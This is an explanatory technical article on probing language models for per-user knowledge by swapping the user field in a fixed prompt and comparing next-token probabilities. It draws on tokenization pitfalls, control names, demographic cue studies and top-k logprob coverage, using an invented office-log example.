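# Measuring what a language model has learned about individual users by comparing its output probabilities

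## What is measured: a model's next-token probabilities for different users

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot produces an answer by repeatedly computing these probabilities, picking a continuation and adding it to the text. Companies and researchers also train such models on records of what particular people did, and one model often serves many people at once. The model can therefore learn to process the string "Anna" differently from the string "Bogdan", either because the training data records the two people doing different things or because training rewarded different answers to them.

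We can test whether a model has learned something about individual users by keeping a prompt fixed, changing only the part that names the user, and comparing the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. This is more direct than reading the generated text, which is a poor test. Two users can get the same word even when the model gives it very different probabilities for each of them, and when the software picks continuations at random, one user can get different words on two tries.

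In an invented office of a few dozen people, software logs a line when someone starts work, always in the same form: "User: Anna. Time: 09:00. First action: email". Anna usually opens her email first, Bogdan usually opens his calendar, and their colleagues do some of each. An engineer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on this log, which means she continues its training until it predicts these lines better. She gives the model an unfinished line, "User: {name}. Time: 09:00. First action:", once with Anna's name in place of {name} and once with Bogdan's. The fixed words are the template, the slot in braces is the user field, and each filled-in version is a variant. She wants to know whether the model's next-token probabilities after the last colon differ between the two variants and, if so, whether training on the log caused the difference.

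### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

A model reads and predicts text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Common words tend to be one token each, while rarer strings are split into several. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models for the bank Revolut, gives the example of a card description, "metal plan", which its tokenizer splits into "met", "al" and "plan". Names are split in the same way, which complicates comparisons between users when one user's name is rarer than another's.

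For each position in the text the network computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. From the hidden state $h$ at the last position it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, $z = Wh + b$, where training has set the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. Scores can be any size and of either sign, so a function known as the softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

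Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives next-token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one token's score while the other scores stay the same lowers the probability of every other token. If "email" has a lower probability after Bogdan's name than after Anna's, its score may be the same in both cases, and the difference may come from a higher score for "calendar" after Bogdan's name.

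Most interfaces return the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A logprob is never positive, a value of 0 means certainty, and raising $e$ to the logprob gives the probability. Logarithms keep very small probabilities readable. They also simplify calculations for answers of several tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the answer's logprob is the sum of those tokens' logprobs.

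Interfaces also rarely return the whole vocabulary. What one usually gets is a top-k list, the $k$ most probable tokens with their logprobs. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, printed lists of this kind with $k = 5$ for BERT-large, an early model that fills in a blank. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___" (he was a French composer) the list was as follows, with the probabilities worked out from the logprobs:

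| Token | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| London | −3.5 | 0.030 |
| Vienna | −3.6 | 0.027 |
| Berlin | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| Brussels | −4.0 | 0.018 |

The five tokens account for about 70% of the probability. The other 30% is spread over thousands of lower-ranked tokens, so a token missing from the list can still have a nonzero probability. For another composer, Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the birthplace list began with Rome, Florence (the correct answer) and Naples, with log probabilities of −1.8, −1.8 and −1.9, or probabilities of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.15. Someone who saw only the first word of each answer, "Paris" and "Rome", could not tell that Paris was clearly more probable than the alternatives while Rome was about as probable as Florence and Naples.

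### Comparing two users

Write $T$ for the template, $A$ and $B$ for the two users, and $y$ for a possible next token. The probe compares

$$P(y \mid T, A) \quad \text{with} \quad P(y \mid T, B)$$

for one token of interest, such as "email", or for every token one can see. The weights of the model are the same on both sides and so is every word of the template. Apart from numerical noise, then, any difference comes from the content of the user field. That is a weaker conclusion than "the model learned this from Anna's log". A name carries more into the prompt than the identity of a colleague: it has a certain length in tokens, and the original pretraining has already tied it to a language, a gender and perhaps some famous people. Nor does either probability have to be right. Bogdan may have changed jobs last month, and a model with the old log in its weights would still separate him from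 Anna.

"Per-user behaviour" can mean what the model predicts a user will do or how the model acts toward that user, and the probe returns probabilities in both cases. In the office log, the tokens after "First action:" describe something Anna does. A high probability for "email" is a prediction about her, and the model need not treat her differently from anyone else. When her name is in a chat assistant's instructions, the next tokens are the assistant's own reply. If their probabilities differ between Anna and Bogdan, the model acts differently toward them, and one may get a longer answer or a refusal.

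*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect the answers users get, examined both what models predict about a user and how the same models answer that user's questions. To measure the predictions, the researchers inserted the sentence "I think the {demographic attribute} of this user is" after the user's introduction and recorded the surprisal (the negative logprob) of each possible value. They examined the answers separately. The two results can differ because a model can predict a great deal about someone and still give that person the standard reply.

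The distinction between predicting a user's behaviour and acting for the user is less clear for agents, which are models whose output other software carries out. If the engineer connects the office model to Anna's computer, the token "email" opens her mail program. The probability of that token is the same as before, but what was a forecast of her habits is now an action on her behalf. Which kind of behaviour the probability measures depends on whose tokens come next and what happens to them afterwards.

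### Why the outputs and not the hidden states

Another well-known way to look for information about users in a model has a similar name, "probing". Researchers record the model's hidden states as it processes text, then train a separate, usually simple, classifier on them to predict some property of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. *Inside-Out* (2025), which studies factual knowledge, distinguishes "external" scores, which use the observable token probabilities, from "internal" ones, such as those from a linear classifier on hidden states.

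A successful classifier shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it when generating text. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats this caution from an earlier review of the method. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could tell whether the name signed under a message was a woman's or a man's with an accuracy of 0.717 at its best layer, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

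High accuracy can also come from the text alone. The dashboard classifiers scored between 0.94 and 0.98 when the researchers applied them after a prompt that asks about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared them with a predictor that used only weighted counts of words and character sequences in the conversations, with no pretrained model, and it scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The role-played users' wording was enough to reveal what the classifiers were meant to predict. These accuracies therefore cannot establish that the model represents its user, though it may.

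The problem is worse with a user field, because the attribute of interest is written in the prompt. A classifier that separates "User: Anna" from "User: Bogdan" may have recovered only the name. Comparing next-token probabilities avoids this because it detects a difference only when the name changes the prediction. It also needs no access to the model's internals and no extra classifier. However, it detects only what the chosen template brings out. For example, a model with detailed information about Bogdan's afternoons can make nearly the same predictions for him as for other users when the template sets the time to 09:00.

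The output-based approach descends from fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, traces these "cloze" prompts to a 1953 paper by Taylor. Petroni and colleagues applied them to pretrained models with LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model predicted the missing word. They accepted only single-token answers, because longer answers depend on decoding settings that make the model's knowledge harder to measure. BERT-large ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains that for models that read left to right, such as GPT-2, the test uses only sentences with the blank at the end, so the missing word is the next token. The office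 prompt has the same form, with Anna in place of Dante, but the user probe compares the model's answer with its answer for another user rather than with a database of facts.

### How an arbitrary string comes to carry a person's habits

Unlike Dante's name, most staff numbers and usernames appear in few documents. *UserIdentifier* (Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a string with no meaning can shift a model's predictions, using models that are small by present standards. The task was sentiment analysis, which here meant predicting the rating or mood that went with a piece of text. People express themselves differently. For example, "That is just great!" is praise from one person and sarcasm from another, but a model that sees only the words has to give both the same label.

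Their remedy was to assign each user a fixed string and put it in front of everything that user wrote, in training and in testing. In their illustration a user called "bee" gets the string "Beh KY" and a user called "kat" gets "anka Sau". Nothing else about the training changes. It minimises the usual classification loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Pr(y \mid [u; x]; \theta)$$

where $x$ is the text, $u$ the identifier, $[u; x]$ the two joined together, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights of the model. The strings use the model's existing vocabulary, and the method adds no parameters for individual users.

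Training puts a user's habit into the weights by adjusting them to reduce the loss. Suppose bee gives low ratings in friendly language. At first the model gives the low rating too little probability, so the loss is large, and the training step adjusts the weights to make a low rating more probable for friendly text after "Beh KY". Kat writes equally friendly reviews but gives high ratings, so her examples make a high rating more probable for friendly text after "anka Sau". If the reviews are otherwise alike, only the string distinguishes the two cases, so reducing the loss on both requires making the prediction depend on the string.

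The researchers tried five types of identifier: real usernames, consecutive numbers, random digits, random tokens containing non-alphanumeric characters, and random tokens from the entire vocabulary. On film reviews from IMDB, with 1,012 users and ten possible ratings, a RoBERTa-base model gave these accuracies:

| Identifier in front of each review | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| None | 45.1% |
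| Consecutive numbers | 50.1% |
| Ten random digits | 47.4% |
| Ten random non-alphanumeric tokens | 51.7% |
| Ten random tokens from the whole vocabulary | 52.5% |

Real usernames were available only for a collection of tweets, where they raised accuracy from 84.7% to 87.1%, the same increase as random strings produced. This result is more relevant to the office log, where the identifiers are ordinary names.

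Random digits do much worse than random tokens, which Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute to overlap between users' identifiers. Each position in a digit string has ten possible values, against 400 for the non-alphanumeric tokens and 47,400 for the whole vocabulary, so digit strings resemble one another more, which makes users harder for the model to distinguish. With ten-token identifiers and 1,012 users, any given token in one person's string also appears, on average, in the strings of about 25 other people if the pool holds 400 tokens. If the pool is the whole vocabulary, the average is about 0.2, and most tokens appear in only one person's string. The explanation is plausible, but the kind of token changes along with the size of the pool, so the comparison does not isolate overlap as the cause.

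Longer identifiers did not help. At 200 tokens, even the best type fell to 40.1%, because the identifier displaced part of the review. On new users with no identifier, the model did about as well as a conventionally trained one, scoring 50.4% against 50.9% on IMDB. These scores are higher because IMDB is a different set of reviews. The model's knowledge of individual users seems to have depended on their identifiers being in the input.

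These accuracies are averages over reviews by different people. They show that the strings carried usable information, but they don't measure how much any one string changes a prediction. To measure that, one would hold a single review $x$ fixed and compare $\Pr(y \mid [u_{\text{bee}}; x])$ with $\Pr(y \mid [u_{\text{kat}}; x])$. This is the earlier comparison with a rating $y$ in place of the next token.

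### Models trained on behaviour logs

Current models of human behaviour are far larger, but most identify a person by their history, not their name. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, write phone logs as text, with entries such as "(1, 20, home, Gaming)", and fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to predict the tokens of the next activity. The prompt contains the user's recent history and a list of candidate activities. Gong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *BehaveGPT*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on phone logs that include those of 81,102 users. Its inputs are codes for weekday, time, place and event. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, recorded a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a separate model for each.

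Banks and shops work at a larger scale. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained the Revolut models on 26 million anonymised user records containing 24 billion events. These models learned by filling in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) describes a design it calls standard for such systems, which represents each event as a vector instead of a token from a vocabulary. A small network computes the vector from the event's price, category, description and other features, and the main model predicts which event in a catalogue comes next.

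Researchers and companies are also interested in office data. According to Stanford's *How AI could uncover the hidden ways people work together* (2026), Yankai Wang and Amir Goldberg plan a "large coordination model" that would predict the next event in an organisation from anonymised calendars, emails and shared documents. Meta collected its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for AI training, then suspended the programme after protests and an internal leak. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

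How a model identifies people determines what can be varied when comparing two users. With the phone-log prompts of Meng and colleagues, one user's history has to be swapped for another's, which changes everything in the history as well as the person. With the individual models of Shaikh and colleagues, the model itself has to be swapped. A comparison can change only the name or ID if the model was trained on text that puts that field next to the behaviour, as every line of the office log does.

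## Building a fixed prompt in which only the user changes

The best template is usually a line of the kind the model learned from, cut off just before the word that might differ between users. For the office log, one such template is "User: {name}. Time: 09:00. First action:". If the engineer stopped after "09:00.", the most probable next token would be " First" for every user, with a probability close to 1, and the probe would show almost no difference between Anna and Bogdan, however much the model had learned about them.

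Chat models need more care because a reply can open with "Sure" or "Based on" before the informative part. An instruction can prevent this. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) ended its medical and legal questions with a request to answer only "Yes" or "No".

No other word in the template may depend on the user. "Her first action" would bring in Anna's gender, and the title "Mrs." would convey marriage as well as gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring decisions, found that this affected the salaries GPT-3.5 estimated. The fixed details should also be plausible for every user. If Bogdan never starts before noon, "Time: 09:00" puts him in a situation the log doesn't cover.

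### Ending on a token boundary

The template has to end where a token ends, as well as where a word ends. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the log line contains the tokens ":" and " email", with the space in the second token. If the engineer types a space after the colon, the prompt ends in a separate space token, and only "email" without a space can complete the line. The tokenizer does not produce that sequence, so it did not appear in training.

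*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. In one example, the prompt ends in "natural language processin". The obvious continuation is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In the training data, "processing" was always a single token, so the split into "process" and "in" is evidence of a different word.

In a test that asked models to repeat a text and supplied the start of the repetition, Qwen3-32B continued program code correctly 88% of the time when the supplied part ended on a token boundary and 5% when it ended inside a token. The logprob of the correct token fell by 7.5 on average, which means its probability fell by a factor of about 1,900. Larger models did no better. The problem mostly doesn't arise in English prose if the prompt ends in a complete word with no space after it, but logs can look more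 like code, where tokenizers merge runs of punctuation. In a log with entries such as `"first_action":"email"`, the three characters `":"` may be one token, and a template that stops after the colon would split it.

Although both variants contain the same cut, the distortion it causes may not cancel in a comparison. The cut can move most of the probability away from the answers of interest, and the engineer would then be comparing only the small amounts that remain.

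Moving even one space can change a result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looked at multiple-choice tests whose prompts end in "Answer:" and moved the space after the colon from the prompt into the answer token. On MMLU, a large exam-style test, this raised the accuracy of all 15 models, mostly by less than two points, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place. The paper also reports a gain of over 11 points on another test.

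To check a template, the engineer can tokenize it with and without an answer attached. The boundary is sound if

$$\text{encode}(\text{template} + \text{answer}) = \text{encode}(\text{template}) + \text{encode}(\text{answer})$$

where the plus sign joins strings on the left and lists of tokens on the right. The equation should hold for every user and every answer she plans to count. The user field has boundaries too. If a colleague appears as "Bogdan K.", the full stop after the field produces "..", which some tokenizers treat as one token, so the template itself has changed.

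Software can also repair a bad ending. Token healing removes the last token and allows only continuations that begin with the removed characters. Xu and colleagues report that it brought Qwen3-32B back up to 94% on code but only 83% on German. A method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) accounts for every token sequence that could cover the prompt, and it reached 100% on both. People who write their own templates can usually end the prompt at a different point instead.

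### Format, position and candidate answers

A model fine-tuned on plain log lines continues a string of text, while a chat model continues a conversation made of messages with roles such as "user" and "assistant". The expected layout varies widely between chat models, according to the Hugging Face documentation page *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*. Many chat models need a marker to open the assistant's turn before the reply can begin, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a setting that adds it. Without the marker, the next token may belong to the user's message, in which case the engineer would be measuring what a user is likely to type.

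Another setting leaves the last message open so that the model continues a partly written reply. This lets the office template work in a chat model, with the name and time in the user's message and "First action:" at the start of the reply. Hugging Face warns against combining the two settings, because one starts a new message and the other continues an existing one. Chat markers normally prevent the partial token problem at the start of a reply, but a reply begun by hand can still end partway through a token.

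The engineer trained the model on raw lines, so she should probe it with raw lines. If she wrapped them in a chat format and found no difference, she could not tell whether the model had learned nothing about Anna or the new format had failed to bring out what it had learned.

The user field should also appear where it did in the training data and stay in the same place in every prompt. In a chat, the name can go in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) or in the user's own message. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found that information about the user had a stronger effect in the user's message, and attributes this to its later position. The paper notes that an earlier study by Neumann and colleagues found more bias with the system prompt. It is therefore unsettled which position has the stronger effect,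 but a probe that put Anna's name in one place and Bogdan's in the other could not separate the effect of position from that of identity.

Before running anything, the engineer should write down which answers she will count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible comparisons for each pair of users, and some will look striking by chance. She can take the list from the actions in the log, such as email, calendar, chat and browser, each written exactly as it appears after the colon. Actions that share a first token, such as "video call" and "video editor", need a second step because the next token alone can't distinguish them.

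Researchers also need to choose the kind of outcome they will measure in advance. Keita and colleagues had models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for the same candidates. Male versions of a résumé received higher salary estimates, while the job lists tilted only slightly towards managerial posts. A researcher who chose between these outcomes after seeing the results could report a clear gender gap or almost none.

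### Which values go in the user field

Anna and Bogdan alone produce one difference and nothing to judge it against. The other values supply the comparison.

| Value | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Users of interest | Anna, Bogdan | The difference in question |
| Other real users | The rest of the office | How much users normally differ |
| Generic subject | "this person" | The model's default answer |
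| Invented names | Marta, who never worked there | What an unfamiliar name does by itself |
| Twins | anna@sales.example, lena@sales.example | Whether the person or the department matters |

A gap of ten percentage points between Anna and Bogdan would mean little if any two colleagues differed by that much. Measuring the gaps between other people in the office shows whether they do.

A generic subject gives a default, which can later help correct for answers the model commonly gives for everyone. The generic subject should fill the same field as a user's identity, because leaving the field out changes more than the identity. Weeber and colleagues had models judge who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit, and adding any information about the user lowered accuracy, by up to seven points. A default is also not necessarily neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess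 users' race from prompts that gave no hint about them, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 tended to answer "Unknown".

Invented names show what the model does when it can't know the person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) used them to calibrate a test of whether models recognise people and projects. Only a name and a short description changed in its prompt template, and a response counted only if it contained a specific true fact that wasn't in the prompt. Invented people scored at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented papers scored higher, at 0.06, because a descriptive title gives a model something to guess from. An invented username such as "calendar_fan_07" would have the same problem, because it hints at the user's interests.

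Next-token probabilities have no such floor near zero, since "email" is a reasonable guess after any name. Several invented names are therefore better than one, and the spread of their probabilities matters as much as the average. Keita and colleagues took a similar precaution with demographic groups, using at least 670 different full names on each group's résumés so that no group was represented by only a few names.

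Pairing a real user with a twin, an invented person who has the same affiliation, helps separate what the model has learned about the user from what it has learned about the affiliation. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this idea in *user awareness in frontier models*, where they paired well-known AI researchers with invented people at the same employers. In the office example, suppose no Lena exists. If "lena@sales.example" produces the same probabilities as Anna's address, the model may have learned about the sales department and nothing about Anna.

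### The same identity, signalled in different ways

A prompt can identify someone by name, explicit description, e-mail address or past messages, which researchers call cues. Much of the work on bias in language models has used a single cue to represent a whole group, and several recent studies tested whether a different cue would have led to the same conclusion. These studies concern groups rather than individuals, but they use the same kind of comparison as the office probe.

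Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with three models and 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White, and male or female, with a first name, previous conversations by a person from that group, or a label such as "User is a Black male". They also signalled race by rewriting requests in African American Vernacular English, and compared the answers with those to the standard English originals. For each prompt, they calculated how much a cue changed the answer compared with using no cue, then correlated these changes.

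The shifts produced by different lists of first names correlated at about 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. For a given cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98, while shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at 0.66. Part of this contrast probably comes from the baseline, because adding any line about the user moves the answer in a way common to both groups. A baseline with a generic subject in the user field would have removed this shared movement.

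The conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues conflicted in the same way over gender, also in eight of the nine combinations. A study with a single cue would have disagreed with the direction most cues supported in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of the differences are small, and samples this large can establish the direction of even a very small one. Names rarely disagreed with the majority of cues, but they also showed little difference between the groups.

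Weeber and colleagues compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories, each in two versions, across seven models. The results seemed to agree more, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but the number of significant differences between groups varied widely by cue. It ranged from 1 in 24 comparisons for names in the system prompt to 20 in 24 for explicit statements in the user's message. Conversation histories written by real people produced nine, and another cue gave exactly the same pattern in only two of those nine.

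These figures are compatible because the correlations compare the answers themselves. Some questions get a "yes" whoever asks, so answers can correlate strongly across cues even when the small differences between groups change from one cue to another. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, which may be why their correlations are lower.

Explicit labels often have larger effects than names. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe themselves as members of 15 demographic groups. All five models used fewer stereotyped words when the prompt indicated the group with a name instead of a label. When the prompt directly assigned Gemma 3 27B the role of a Hispanic person by label, the model wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, but it wrote all of them in English when the prompt used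 a Hispanic surname instead. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) replaced labels with culturally associated names in a set of moral dilemmas, and most models showed less net bias.

### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that cues differ in how strongly they signal the group. The researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, and these are the shares of prompts with a Black cue for which the answer was "Black":

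| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, by source list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

A weak effect from a name may thus mean that the model did not connect the name with the intended group, or that it connected the name with something else. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French. In the study by Lutz and colleagues, the surname in "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" was chosen to signal a Black American, but a model portrayed him as a history enthusiast from Paris.

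The other reason is that cues carry information besides identity. Past conversations, for example, make a prompt longer and raise its reading level, while writing the prompt in dialect lowers its reading level. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. A cue can also change a model's answers without the model recognizing the group. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers.

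When a prompt includes a user's past messages, much of the information they add is their topic. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations before salary questions. Gemma 3 12B's recommendations for two users differed by about $1,680 on average when they had discussed different topics and about $1,500 when they had discussed the same topic. In both cases, it hardly mattered whether the users belonged to the same demographic group. With Llama 3.1 8B, discussing luxury travel was associated with higher recommendations, and discussing a job search with lower ones. A group that discusses job searches more often can therefore receive lower salary recommendations even if the model has inferred nothing about the group.

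The parts of a cue can be measured separately. Keita and colleagues compared male and female résumés that differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". All five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 1% to 3%. Using 300 résumés and four of the models, they then varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions changed the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. *It's How You Ask* similarly varied writing style and the name under a message independently, and style had the larger effect on the output.

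### A probe that uses only one cue

A result from one cue may not hold for others. If the engineer varies only first names and finds a difference, she can conclude that the model predicts different actions after "Anna" and "Bogdan" in that position, but not that it would do so after their e-mail addresses. Finding no difference between the names would not rule out a difference between the addresses. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that occur in real use, reporting the result for each cue and the range across them, and examining what else each cue adds to the prompt.

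Disagreement between cues means something somewhat different for individual users than for groups. A Black first name and a Black dialect are supposed to evoke the same group through associations from pretraining, but Anna's staff number has no such association with Anna. If the log contains only names, we would expect a model to separate the two users by name and not by number, and this result shows only that its knowledge is tied to the name. When an application will pass e-mail addresses to the model, the engineer should probe with addresses even if the training data used names.

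Past activity is the hardest cue to interpret in this setting. Five earlier log lines in which Anna opened her email identify her, but they also show the habit that the probe is meant to detect. A model that was never trained on her data could still predict "email" by continuing the pattern, and it would do so just as readily if the same five lines had Bogdan's name.

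## Reading the top-k probabilities and comparing them across users

With the template fixed, each request returns a list of probable next tokens, and the engineer can put two users' lists side by side. Suppose the office log also has lines for people starting work again after lunch. She runs the template "User: {name}. Time: 14:00. First action:" for Anna and for Bogdan, on a server that returns the five most probable tokens. These are the (invented) results:

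| Rank | Anna | Probability | Bogdan | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email | 0.52 | email | 0.61 |
| 2 | deploy | 0.24 | review | 0.14 |
| 3 | review | 0.12 | meeting | 0.11 |
| 4 | meeting | 0.06 | call | 0.05 |
| 5 | call | 0.03 | report | 0.03 |

If the server always picks the most probable token, it writes "email" for both Anna and Bogdan, so the output alone doesn't show that the model's predictions for them differ. The probability of "deploy", here meaning to release a new version of the company's software, is 0.24 for Anna, but the token isn't on Bogdan's list. The lowest probability on his list is 0.03, so "deploy" can't be above 0.03 for him. If the server picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, we would expect "deploy" about 24 times in 100 tries for Anna and at most 3 times for Bogdan.

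### What interfaces return

How much of the distribution you can see depends on who runs the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can see the probability of every token in the vocabulary. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested the 200 most probable tokens from small open-weight models. Companies that sell access to their own models return probabilities for far fewer tokens, or for none.

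OpenAI returns logprobs on request, for up to 20 tokens per position according to *openai responses options*, a file in a third-party programming library. Not every model supports this, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that newer reasoning models especially may accept different parameters. In the user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error message from GPT-5 models saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs, but also reports getting some from GPT-5.1.

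The reasoning setting probably explains much of this. In another thread, titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to "none", but got an empty list when the request also forced the reply into a fixed data format. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used the same setting to get logprobs for five tokens per position from GPT-5.1 and three GPT-5.4 models.

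Switching reasoning off also makes the probabilities easier to interpret. A model that reasons first generates a long text before its answer, and that text can differ between requests. If the reasoning has already reached the answer "email", the probability of "email" will be close to 1, whatever the model would have predicted from the name alone. The drawback is that people may use the model with reasoning on, in which case the probe measures a mode they don't use.

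Montero-Porras and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because they lacked logprobs. The evidence on Gemini is mixed. Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, rejected a logprob request in OpenAI's format, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that this format did not support them. However, LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, documents a setting for Google's models that returns up to five tokens per position. Access can vary with the model, request format and settings, so the safest way to check is to send a trial request.

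Without logprobs, one can still sample many replies and count them, but this takes many more queries. In a synthetic test with 128-token sequences in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) needed about 600 times as many queries with samples as with probabilities to reach the same accuracy. A single next token is much easier to estimate than a whole sequence, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 will still appear only once in a thousand replies on average.

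### Coverage

Coverage is the share of total probability on the tokens one can see or has chosen to count. The probabilities of Anna's five tokens add up to 0.97 and those of Bogdan's to 0.94, so 3% of the probability is on other tokens for her and 6% for him.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much probability lists of different lengths captured in 12 language models:

| Tokens in the list | Share of total probability |
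|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

These figures come from running text, which contains many easy tokens, such as the second half of a long word. A user probe is designed to stop where several continuations are plausible, so its coverage can be lower. When BERT-large predicted where Adolphe Adam died, its top five places had only about 70% of the probability in total. The engineer therefore needs to calculate coverage for each prompt instead of relying on a general figure.

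High coverage doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is on the list. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave their models multiple-choice questions and checked whether the 200 most probable tokens included every valid answer letter. All the letters were included for 84.0% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, which has four options, and for 78.6% in MMLU-Pro, which has ten. The missing letters had so little probability that coverage of the valid answers stayed above 96% on every test. Leaving them out hardly affects a total or an average, but even 200 tokens may not be enough to calculate how many times more probable a letter is for one user than for another.

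Coverage can also be low when every likely token is visible, because the model puts its probability on tokens that aren't answers, such as "Sure" or "The". Montero-Porras and colleagues, whose models had to choose a number, added up the probabilities of valid numbers among the top five tokens. If the sum was below 0.90, they excluded the case from any analysis that needed the whole distribution. This rule avoids guesswork but removes cases where a model spreads its probability over many answers. In the office, it would tend to exclude the colleagues with the most varied habits, so those remaining would look more predictable than the office as a whole. Keeping those colleagues and reporting a range for the probabilities missing from the list would be better.

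### When a token is missing from one list

A missing token can't be more probable than the least probable token on the list, and it can't have more than the probability left over. For a token $y$ that is not in the list $L$,

$$0 \le P(y) \le \min\left(1 - \sum_{i \in L} P(i),\ \min_{i \in L} P(i)\right)$$

The tokens on Bogdan's list leave 0.06 of the probability for all other tokens, and the least probable token on the list has 0.03. "Deploy" isn't on the list, so its probability for him is between 0 and 0.03. Anna's is 0.24, which is between 0.21 and 0.24 higher and at least eight times as large.

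"Report" is missing from Anna's list, but her probability for it could be as high as 0.03, which is Bogdan's value, so the two may be identical. A token's absence from one list is evidence of a difference only if its probability on the other list is higher than the maximum it could have on the first.

The bound can fail on some servers because, as Shapiro and colleagues note, they always return the token they picked, even if it ranks below the top k. If the server picked a token with a probability of 0.001, that would be the smallest value on the list, but tokens missing from the list could be more probable. The engineer should leave out the extra token before reading off the smallest value.

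The comparison should include every token that appears on either list, plus one category for all other tokens. If she compared only the tokens on both lists, she would leave out "deploy", which shows the largest difference.

Renormalising means dividing each probability by the total so that the visible or counted answers add up to 1. Doing this before comparing users can create a difference between them. If the engineer counted only "email" and "deploy", the renormalised probability of "email" would be 0.68 for Anna and at least 0.95 for Bogdan. The gap would grow from 9 percentage points to at least 27, because half of Anna's remaining probability is on "deploy", while almost all of Bogdan's is on actions that the engineer didn't count.

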